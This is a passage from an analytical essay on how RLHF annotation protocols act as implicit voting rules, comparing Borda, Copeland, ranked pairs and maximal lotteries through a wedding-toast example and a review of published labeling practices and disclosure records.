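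But those agreement rates measure how closely the models' judgments match those of this particular group. On average, each annotator's judgments are the basis for more than 1.3 million training pairs. The annotators also had limited freedom, since they followed guidelines that language models had drafted for each pair and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. The paper acknowledges that this may lose minority preferences. About 74% of pairs are low in controversy according to the developers' AI labels, so the concern applies mainly to the rest.

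Suppose the pipeline processes a large public dataset of wedding toasts, and 12 of 20 annotators like teasing. A gold model trained on their pooled labels ranks B first. The filter then removes or reverses every label preferring A to B, so the final data unanimously favor B over A. If 14 of the 20 had liked teasing, the gold model would have ranked A first and the filter would have removed the opposite labels. When a developer recruits 20 people at random from the running example's population, the gold model ranks A first about a quarter of the time. Adding more machine-labeled pairs wouldn't change those odds, because the filter would still depend on the same 20 people's labels.

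## How much the voting rule matters in practice

If annotators disagree mainly because some of them make mistakes, the voting rule hardly matters. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and ordinary carelessness could explain that. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each annotator finds it independently with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 73% when p is about 84%. (This and the other worked figures in this section are original derivations unless a source is named.)

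A majority of three such annotators is right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem generalizes this. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

When responses differ only in quality, Borda and Copeland agree, so pooled single labels lead to the same ranking. The protocol then affects only how many labels a developer needs. This would be a simple explanation of why RLHF works well despite violating many axioms of voting theory, although Xiao and colleagues attribute its success to the one-label protocol instead.

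### Mistakes or different tastes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were divided.

Those rates don't show that tastes differ, because mistakes alone could produce them. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and if each were independently right 88% of the time, they would also split on about 39% of pairs. Strong disagreements are harder to explain as mistakes. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second.

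The researchers also read samples of the divided pairs and assigned each one or more of ten causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
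| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row concerns correctness, and even there two careful people may weigh the same error differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes.

The evidence on why annotators disagreed is good but indirect. When three researchers classified the same pairs separately, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even when one response is much longer than the other, length may not be the reason annotators disagreed, because some of them may have read carelessly.

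Having many annotators per item doesn't establish how much of their disagreement is real and how much is noise, either. In PluriHarms, which had 100 annotators per prompt, the prompts' features and the annotators' recorded traits left most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The unexplained variation could be personal taste or inconsistency, and the near-equivalent prompts described earlier showed that some of it is inconsistency. Real disagreement and noise are probably both common, but nobody has measured their proportions well.

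The causes of disagreement among annotators suggest that the voting rule often decides how long a chatbot's answers are or whether they come as bulleted lists. Many users would not care much about either. Refusals matter more, because a user who is refused may not get an answer they needed.

Reward models seem to score divided pairs much like agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one made predictions less extreme. On MultiPref, for example, the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence on agreed pairs fell from 79% to 67%. However, reward models' predictions for divided and agreed pairs were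 still similar.

The researchers had more success with a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response rather than a single number. It scored 0.16 higher at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Running several rules on the same preferences

The most direct test is to apply each voting rule to real preferences over many responses and count how often the winner changes. Few studies have done anything similar, and there seems to be no published count for the responses that reward models learn from. The usual datasets make such a count difficult. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair but only two responses per prompt, in which case Borda and Copeland always agree. Datasets with more responses per prompt often have only one judge.

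*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a simulation with the same preferences as the running example, but different names for the responses. RLHF gave the response corresponding to toast B a probability close to 1, while a method designed to respect majorities did the same for toast A. This confirms that the theory holds in actual training, at least in a small synthetic case where the researchers chose the preferences.

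*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares rules on written statements with synthetic preferences, and on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Its measure is based on veto power. Roughly, a group may veto a share of the options in proportion to its size, and a winner scores badly if vetoes would have to be much weaker for it to survive. In the wedding example, the 40% and the 60% could each veto one of the three toasts. The 40% would veto A and the 60% would veto C, which leaves B.

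In both kinds of data, Borda did best of the standard rules on this measure and plurality did worst. On the written statements, plurality did worse than picking at random. The rules must therefore have chosen different winners at least some of the time, though the comparison measures how acceptable the winners were rather than how often they differed. A measure that rewarded first choices would have favored plurality.

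In other cases the rules agree. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five versions of a language model that differ in whose ratings went into their training. Borda, Copeland, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Kemeny all gave the same order. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked AI models to choose between pairs of patients, and each model's top-ranked patient was also its Condorcet winner.

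These agreements are weaker evidence than they look. Comparisons of whole language models average over many prompts, so a model that is better on most of them will usually win under any rule. The kidney study looked at one AI model's choices at a time, so it didn't have to reconcile voters with different values. The rules can more easily pick different winners on a single prompt with three very different answers. The one-in-six figure from random three-response datasets is still the closest thing to a general rate.

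### How often majorities form cycles

The Copeland rule has a clear winner when one response beats every other by majority vote. If majority preferences often formed cycles, its advantage over Borda would shrink because there would often be no such response to select.

Real elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.62% of 22,309 internet polls. The remaining polls had cycles or ties, and ties are more likely when few people vote.

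*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three annotators rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. For example, three random rankings of three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%.

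But people don't rank responses at random, and a cycle among poor responses doesn't prevent a good one from beating them all. A similar caution applies to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Its "voters" are measurements such as accuracy, speed and length of output. The paper checked every set of three measurements with every set of three models, and counted a subject if it found even one cycle. Cycles may still be a concern for rubrics, where the voters are criteria that conflict.

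When majorities form a cycle, one way to choose is a maximal lottery. It picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that the pick wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so the running example's lottery always picks A. Adding exact copies of a response only divides its probability among the copies.

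Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied this rule to votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The rule assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means no other model in the data beat it by majority, so cycles did not prevent the choice of a winner.

Differences between groups mattered more. Khalaf and colleagues sorted the votes by the language of the prompt and asked how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their number of votes, would have opposite majorities. For the five most disputed pairs of models, which are extreme cases, this happened 42–47% of the time, mostly because English speakers differed from others. When they instead chose the lottery that gave the worst-off language group the best result, its probability was spread over four models.

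### What the labels are for

Even when a developer knows that a disagreement is real, the right way to settle it depends on why the developer asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide how the model should behave.

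Each purpose supports a different protocol:

| Purpose of the labels | Suitable annotators | Suitable check | Several labels on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who can predict the designers' choices | Compare with the designers' own labels | Usually a majority label |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | A majority label is defensible |
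| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement isn't a good test for a representative sample | Keep the share of votes |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | Agreement isn't a good test | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

For the wedding toasts, the annotators' purpose can matter more than the vote count. If they are meant to apply the judgment of designers who prefer conventional toasts, the 60% who chose A predicted that judgment wrongly, and the designers may overrule them. If their choices are evidence of what guests enjoy, the 60–40 split is the finding, and a majority label would discard it.

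A standard reward model trained on the shares of votes still favors the Borda winner, so keeping the shares isn't enough to preserve the split. A developer who wants the language model to reflect a community's range of views also has to change the later stages, for instance by training several reward models.

Coyne thinks hired annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer accepts their decisions as more than advice. In that case, majority rule is a natural default, partly because people who lose one vote can expect to win others, though this reason doesn't hold if the same people keep losing.

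Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing a protocol for each. A developer might ask experts whether an answer is accurate and keep the majority label, then ask a representative sample about its tone and record the share who chose each label. This seems sensible, but the developer would still need another voting rule to weigh accuracy against tone.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

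Someone might set aside majorities and authority and ask only whether users end up satisfied on average. Suppose each user values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses response x over y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where u is the user's utility and η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At η = 1, even someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks y about 27% of the time. At η = 10, that person almost never does.

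The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible. (A policy here is a set of probabilities for giving each response.)

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this for different rules, assuming unlimited comparisons. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, standard RLHF always gives the Borda winner. For large η, its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². Maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly

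$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about η/2 when η is large. If each user contributes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee better. The upper bound for Borda is D(η)², which gives these values:

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
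| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The first row supports the view that the rule matters little when choices are noisy. At η = 1, the Borda winner always gives users at least 85% of the best possible average. The rule matters more when people choose consistently but want different things.

Some loss is unavoidable because a vote conveys little about how much a person cares. In an example with η = 5 and many responses, a fifth of users value response X at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. X is worth 0.2 on average and every other response is worth 0.08, but they all win almost exactly half their comparisons, so no rule can identify X from single labels. The users who want X care ten times as much as the others, but per person they shift its win probability only about four times as much.

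The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve between straight lines, which gives, for average utilities U,

$$P(x \succ y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}$$

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting the lottery for x and that best policy for y makes the left side at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the lottery's. This ratio is D(η). The proof for Borda must compare both the winner and the best response with an average opponent, so it uses the straight-line bound twice, which squares the ratio.

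These are worst cases, so a better guarantee doesn't mean a better result for every population. In the running example, the maximal lottery always picks A, but B has the higher average under the first set of grades in the opening section.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback applies maximal lotteries to language models. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that an annotator prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent all three win probabilities in the running example, or a cycle. The developer then trains the language model against versions of itself to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues note that for one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no drift penalty, this policy is the maximal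 lottery.

Some of the protocol choices in earlier sections would then matter less. With enough data and an accurate preference model, A wins the toast example whether the developer pools single labels or uses majority labels, and no matter how often C appears. But a developer who lets only the 40% judge A against B would still get B.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports one early test, on summarization, in which a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. This measure suits Nash learning, which optimizes for winning comparisons. The method's main drawback is having to solve a game between two policies, which is harder than maximizing a score.

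### Small gaps and the drift penalty

How much users notice the voting rule also depends on β, since strong optimization magnifies small score gaps. If toasts A and B start out equally likely, β = 10 makes B more than 20 times as likely as A with pooled single labels. With majority labels from groups of five, A's score is only about 0.08 higher than B's, and the same β makes A about twice as likely. With weak optimization, users would see a mixture of toasts under either protocol, so the choice of protocol would affect them less. Strong optimization can make a language model keep returning to a few high-reward responses, which Halpern and colleagues call "preference collapse."

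Limiting drift keeps more variety, but Gölz and colleagues proved that when the language model must stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its bound of D(η) under the same constraint. The exponential growth result relies on a constructed case in which one response is common in the comparison data but the language model almost never writes it.

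For example, suppose η = 10 and 999 users in 1,000 value response Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The remaining user values Y at 1 and the others at 0. Z makes up 99.9% of the responses in the comparison data, so almost all the evidence about X and Y comes from how often they beat Z. Because of the one user who values Y, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does and gets a higher score. If the language model hardly ever writes Z and can't drift far enough to start writing it, strong optimization pushes the model toward Y, although users value X about 100 times as much on average.

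Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and not from RLHF itself. They found that when RLHF clips extreme rewards, its distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to ηB, where B limits how much a response's frequency can differ between the comparison data and the starting model. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. When the two match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a summary for a general audience, they write that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences."

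This is a convincing answer to the exponential result, and it means the source of the compared responses is an important part of the protocol. The mismatch is small if a developer collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but may be much larger if the developer reuses public comparisons of other models' responses. It can also grow if the developer replaces the starting model without collecting new labels.

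The reply supports standard practice only as a way to raise average utility. Even within a constant factor, rules can differ greatly on a particular prompt, and the same minority can lose every time while the average stays high.

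## What developers report about their protocols

An outsider who wants to know which voting rule a reward model applies must first find out how many people labeled each pair. Recent papers disagree about what is typical. Xiao and colleagues write that usually only one annotator labels each comparison, while Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments take a majority vote. In the wedding toast example, single labels lead to B if the reward model pools similar prompts, and majority labels from five or more annotators lead to A.

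### One annotator or a majority

Xiao and colleagues conclude that most comparisons get a label from only one annotator, mainly because a second annotator on every comparison would double the cost. To describe how developers train models such as GPT-4, they quote a 2022 passage about InstructGPT, which gives only the number of responses that contractors ranked per prompt (four to nine). Their conclusion is right for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues confirm that most comparisons got a label from only one contractor. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the labels on a prompt can form a cycle, but InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the responses in order, and one person's ranking can't contain a cycle.

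Halpern and colleagues cite eight works for their claim about majority votes. One is the OpenAI summarization project, where Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison "to maximize label throughput". Another is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which used a language model's probabilities as soft targets for harmlessness, keeping information that a majority label would discard. The other six are an Anthropic paper on red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful responses), a survey, a history of RLHF, a paper on releasing annotator-level labels, and two studies of training methods. Even if some of these describe majority voting as common, a survey or a study of a training method is weak evidence of what companies deploy.

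Stiennon and colleagues tried a majority vote only as a check. On comparisons that enough people had judged, the most common label among three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator.

Independent mistakes alone would produce about the same gain. If they fully explain why the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, as calculated in the previous section. For annotators to match the researchers 72% of the time, each annotator would have to be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time, one point above the measured rate. Under the same assumptions, two annotators would agree 71% of the time, compared with the measured 72%. (This and the other worked figures in this section are original derivations.)

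The fit may be partly luck, since these rates come from different subsets of the data. Still, it suggests that for short summaries of Reddit posts, the annotators mostly shared a standard and applied it imperfectly. In that case, OpenAI lost some accuracy per label by using single labels but probably overruled few real majorities.

Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the early OpenAI projects better. OpenAssistant and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 did combine several people's judgments, but neither is among the eight works that Halpern and colleagues cite. The cited evidence doesn't establish that the claim is true of current deployments, though it could be, since other developers may take majority votes without reporting it.

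### Four published protocols

Four older projects published enough detail for a comparison. Two are OpenAI's summarization project and InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind the third, an early Anthropic chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth, a volunteer project called OpenAssistant. Developers have long since replaced the models from all four projects.

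| | OpenAI summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic chatbot (2022) | OpenAssistant (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | Usually one | Mostly one | One | Three, though settings varied |
| Responses shown together | Two | Four to nine | Two | Two or more |
| Ties and weak preferences | Nine-point confidence scale that allows indifference | Drops ties | Drops ties and the weakest preferences | Annotators drag replies into order |
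| Who labels what | Contractors who passed a test of speed and agreement with staff | About 40 screened contractors | Workers judge replies in their own chats | Volunteers choose a task or get a random one |
| How labels are combined | Pooled | All pairs from each ranking, with equal weight per ranking | Pooled, with equal weight per label | A voting method merges the rankings, then all pairs count |
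| Main reason given | Throughput | Speed and cost | Diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" | Preferences vary too much to rely on one person |
| Likely rule for common requests | Roughly Borda | Borda | Borda, without the weakest preferences | Between Borda and Copeland |

The last row assumes that the reward model pools across similar prompts. It also omits several protocol details that could change a close result.

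Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries for comparison from the current model, earlier models, the original Reddit posters and various baselines. They write that they "didn't have a systematic plan" for this and chose what seemed best at the time. The Borda count averages over opponents, so these choices determined how much weight each opponent had in the average.

To check whether annotators' standards drifted over time, the researchers included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and the posters' own summaries in most batches. This check also made those two kinds of summary more common as opponents.

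In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators instead compared two outputs from the model in training. Since A wins when C is rare enough, the two ways of drawing pairs could favor different toasts even if annotators received identical instructions.

Stiennon and colleagues also used their own judgments after training. They trained each reward model from several random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. This set included only labels on which the annotator was confident enough that the researchers expected to agree with the label at least 80% of the time. If two versions fit the training data equally well but one ranked A first and the other ranked B first, this step would tend to pick the one closer to the researchers' taste.

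The developers did not filter the training data in the same way, because their attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the rest, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help either. These results are a good reason to keep every label, which also keeps minority opinions in the data.

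For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues limited each customer to 200 prompts, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the topics. Contractors, rather than customers, judged the responses. To test how much the result depended on which contractors they used, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training.

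A drop of about 3 points suggests that the reward model learned mostly shared preferences. But the test compares people OpenAI recruited and screened in the same way, so it can't show how well they represented anyone else. It also measures average accuracy, which could hide a large difference on the few prompts that divide people.

### Workers who vote on their own conversations

Anthropic's workers chatted with a language model instead of judging a batch of prepared pairs. At every turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the one to continue with. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

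With this design, only the worker who asks a question labels the answers to it. A worker who likes jokes may ask for funny toasts, while one who dislikes them may ask for formal ones, so the preferences on each kind of request come from the people who tend to make it. That may suit users, who also judge answers to their own questions, but it breaks the assumption that the labels on a pair come from a random sample of annotators.

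A worker's early choices also determine which responses they compare later. Suppose a worker picks the teasing toast and asks for a shorter version. Only workers who chose teasing compare the short teasing toasts, so the reward model learns which one is best from people who enjoy teasing. The 40% who prefer B refine conventional toasts instead.

Bai and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their data on harmful requests. Workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations kept moving in a harmful direction. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others have workers choose mainly the replies that improve the conversation.

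The relative amounts of data also set how much weight each goal gets. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. If a developer simply mixes them, helpfulness gets more than twice the weight of harmlessness in the loss, even though each annotator's opinion counts the same on every label.

Workers also reported how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Like the strength filter described earlier, this helps A if everyone prefers B to C only slightly, because the B–C labels are then dropped.

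When Bai and colleagues first looked for their most productive workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. They evaluated these workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not remove workers for disagreeing with Anthropic's researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

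This avoids screening out people whose tastes differ from the staff's, but the electorate is still about as small as the one behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so the choice between A and B could again depend on who happened to be recruited. Good writers might also have different tastes in toasts from other people, and measuring their writing would not reveal that.

The filters and weights described earlier, which NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2 and Meta for Llama 2 and 3, can also change whose opinions count even when the annotators stay the same.

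### OpenAssistant's ranked pairs

OpenAssistant is the clearest case of a project choosing a voting method by name. Its volunteers wrote questions and replies, then ranked the replies to each message. Kilcher and colleagues treat combining these rankings as a voting problem and solve it with a variant of ranked pairs, a method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators prefer each one.
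2. Sort the majority preferences from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted.
4. Read the final ranking from the accepted preferences.

Suppose three volunteers rank the wedding toasts and two of them like teasing. All three prefer B to C, so the method accepts that preference first. It then accepts A over B and A over C, each by two votes to one. There is no cycle, so the final ranking is A, B, C.

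Ranked pairs always puts a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda count may not, as the example of the toasts shows. Kilcher and colleagues explain ranked pairs with a different example, in which two people rank A over B over C and one ranks B over A over C. The Borda count gives the same order there, so the example doesn't show what the choice of method changes.

Using ranked pairs probably changed less in practice than the name suggests. The published settings specify three rankings and allow at most two replies to a message, and with two replies, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote. The settings did vary during the project, however.

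With three replies, the method differs from ordinary majority voting only when the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs is designed to break a cycle at its weakest majority, but when three people's rankings produce a cycle among three replies, every majority is two to one. The ranking then depends on a convention for breaking ties, which the published description of the method doesn't include.

Training can cancel the effect of the rule used to merge rankings. Kilcher and colleagues turned each merged ranking back into pairs and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the toast example, merging three people's rankings then has the same effect as taking the majority label of three annotators. A reward model that pools similar weddings still puts B first, and A would need five rankings per wedding to win. The number of volunteers therefore matters more here than the choice between ranked pairs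 and a simple majority.

Kilcher and colleagues write that they chose ranked pairs because preferences vary too much to rely on individual rankers, and because they wanted to preserve those preferences as faithfully as possible. These reasons explain why they merged several rankings, but not why ranked pairs is more faithful than the Borda count, which preserves the size of each majority and can favor broadly acceptable options.

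Their instructions to volunteers support a majority method better. Volunteers had to put accuracy and helpfulness first, penalize replies without adequate warnings, and disregard their personal beliefs and a reply's length. If everyone applies the same guidelines, a minority ranking is more likely to be a mistake. But for a wedding toast, "helpful" may still mean funny to one person and inoffensive to another.

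More than 13,500 volunteers took part, but a small number contributed a large share of the data. The project awarded points partly according to how other users ranked a person's replies, and it published leaderboards. Volunteers who cared about their position therefore had some reason to rank rivals' replies low, a reason paid contractors normally don't have. Kilcher and colleagues describe moderation against spam and trolling, but a moderator would have trouble recognizing a dishonest ranking of two reasonable replies.

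OpenAssistant's public dataset gives each reply's place in the merged ranking but not the individual rankings behind it, so a reply that three people ranked first looks the same as one that won by two votes to one. Outsiders know how the rankings were merged but can't test how often a different method would have changed the result.

### Whether anyone chose the rule

Developers mostly say they chose their protocols to get more or better data. OpenAI's summarization researchers wanted throughput, and InstructGPT's researchers wanted to save money and collect comparisons faster. Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied, lightly checked data would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checks. NVIDIA kept its scaled loss largely because it did well on a benchmark. These goals are reasonable, but none is a reason to prefer a compromise over a majority's first choice, or the reverse.

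Some of the same researchers considered fairness when they chose annotators. Stiennon and colleagues write that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect. Ouyang and colleagues tried to recruit people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Their doubts about following the average annotator, mentioned in the opening section, show that they saw how to count annotators' preferences as a separate problem, but they did not resolve it.

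OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated aims give stronger evidence that the voting rule was a by-product. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers instead let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to Coyne, a majority label usually suits OpenAI's aim, while Anthropic's aim gives more reason to keep a record of how workers disagreed, at least where their judgments reflect different views in a community.

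Both companies pooled individual labels and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, although they collected the labels for very different purposes. A shared training recipe and a limited budget explain this similarity better than the purposes do. If purpose had determined how to count the labels, the difference should have led to different methods, or at least to a discussion of why it didn't.

Unclear instructions can make the purpose of a vote uncertain. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne notes that a contractor could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. Suppose some people chose the conventional toast because they thought OpenAI would prefer it, and others because they disliked teasing. The Bradley-Terry loss adds their votes together as if they had all answered the same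 question.

Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify labeling as one of many stages of AI development at which people's preferences conflict. They write that developers usually combine those preferences implicitly or not at all. Their paper proposes a framework and doesn't survey companies, so this claim is more an informed judgment than a measurement. It fits the four projects above, though OpenAssistant is a partial exception.

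Some academic methods make the choice explicit. Coyne describes jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method models each annotator separately, and the developer decides which groups should determine a prediction and in what proportions. A developer could give people who dislike teasing half the seats on a jury that judges toasts, even if they are 40% of the population. Others could then see that decision and object to it.

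Public-input projects also show part of the process. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project with authors from Anthropic, members of the public help choose the principles that a model applies. In Coyne's view, this gives the public some authority, since the model extends the judgments of a representative group instead of the designers'.

Developers who choose the voters openly must still set two rules: how much support a proposed principle needs to be included, and how the included principles combine when they favor different responses. If training draws a principle at random for each comparison, as in Constitutional AI, a principle with 95% support gets the same weight as one that barely qualified. Publishing the final list of principles would not reveal either rule.

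### Possible replies from developers

A company might consider its labeling protocol a trade secret because labels can reveal which products it is planning, what it pays for data and where its models are weak. These are fair reasons to withhold prompts and responses, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of annotators per pair, the share of ties or the method for settling disagreements. OpenAI and Anthropic published much of this protocol information for the older models described here, and none of it includes a customer's prompt.

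A developer can say that it prefers broadly acceptable responses to majority favorites without revealing anything about its data, so secrecy also doesn't explain why a company would leave out its reasons. Competitors would learn little, because the Borda count and majority voting are both textbook methods.

Another reply is that the voting rule in one reward model may have little effect, because human labels are only one influence on a model, alongside example answers, computer-checked tasks, AI judges and safety filters. This is true of many prompts, and a developer could support it by training with two different voting rules and measuring how often the final model's answers change. Without such a test, we can't infer how much the voting rule matters from the number of other influences. Several of those influences also combine conflicting judgments, as described in the section on AI annotators.

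Developers can also cite written specifications of how a model should behave. If a specification requires toasts that suit every guest, the company has chosen B regardless of the annotators' 60–40 split. That choice is legitimate, and it is more transparent than letting a sampling rate or a tie filter determine the result.

But specifications rarely settle everything. Coyne observes that in Constitutional AI, the designers express their preferences by choosing the principles, while the model's training data shapes how it interprets the words. Under a principle that toasts should be "warm and funny", someone or something still has to decide between a warm toast and a funny one. If several AI judges or principles disagree, the developer again needs a rule for combining the answers.

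A company's public account should also match what it does. Coyne warns about developers who present a model as reflecting experts or the public while keeping most of the control themselves. This can make the company appear less responsible for harm. A developer who says plainly that staff overrule annotators avoids the problem, even if some people would prefer a more democratic process.

### Records that would reveal the rule

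A disclosure requirement could ask for a great deal and still miss the voting rule. The number of annotators, their countries, their pay and their instructions are all worth knowing for other reasons. None of them would tell an outsider whether A or B wins. Bachmann and colleagues argue that regulation would benefit from clearer links between general principles, such as accountability, and specific design choices that people can analyze. For reward models, the earlier sections suggest which records would provide that link:

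| Record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Every label or ranking before merging | To rerun the data under a different rule |
| A random code for each annotator | To see who supplied most labels and whether the same people keep losing |
| Ties and strength of preference, with their treatment | To find out whether the developer counted, dropped or reweighted mild opinions |
| The source of each response and the method for choosing pairs | To work out the weight of each opponent |
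| The method for assigning pairs to annotators | To check whether different groups judged different comparisons |
| Each filter, with the data from before and after it | To see whose labels it removed |
| The loss, any weights and the method for selecting the final model | To connect the labels to the scores |

Each annotator's code should stay the same across tasks but needn't identify the annotator. If the code changed with every task, nobody could check whether the people who wanted a teasing toast also lost the vote on retirement speeches. Even random codes carry some privacy risk, since someone's labels may reveal political or religious views. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the full records to an auditor and publishing only totals.

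Totals can still show readers that opinion is divided. Suppose five people judge A against B for each wedding and the developer publishes how often they split each way. In the running example, they would split 3–2 about 58% of the time, split 4–1 about 34% of the time, and agree completely about 9% of the time. If the developer publishes only the majority labels, readers can't tell a 3–2 decision from a unanimous one.

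Some records must show which pair each label belongs to. An overall tie rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the labels on every pair were ties, or that nearly all the ties came from one kind of comparison. Dropping ties might leave the winner unchanged in one case and reverse it in the other. Similarly, a filter that removes 10% of labels at random is very different from one that removes most comparisons between B and C.

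Even complete records wouldn't be enough to determine how far a reward model pools across prompts, because that depends on what the network treats as similar, which a list of labels doesn't show directly. An auditor could test this with new prompts for which many people have ranked the same responses and the Borda and Copeland rules give different winners. The developer would only have to return the reward model's scores for those responses, and could keep its training data private.

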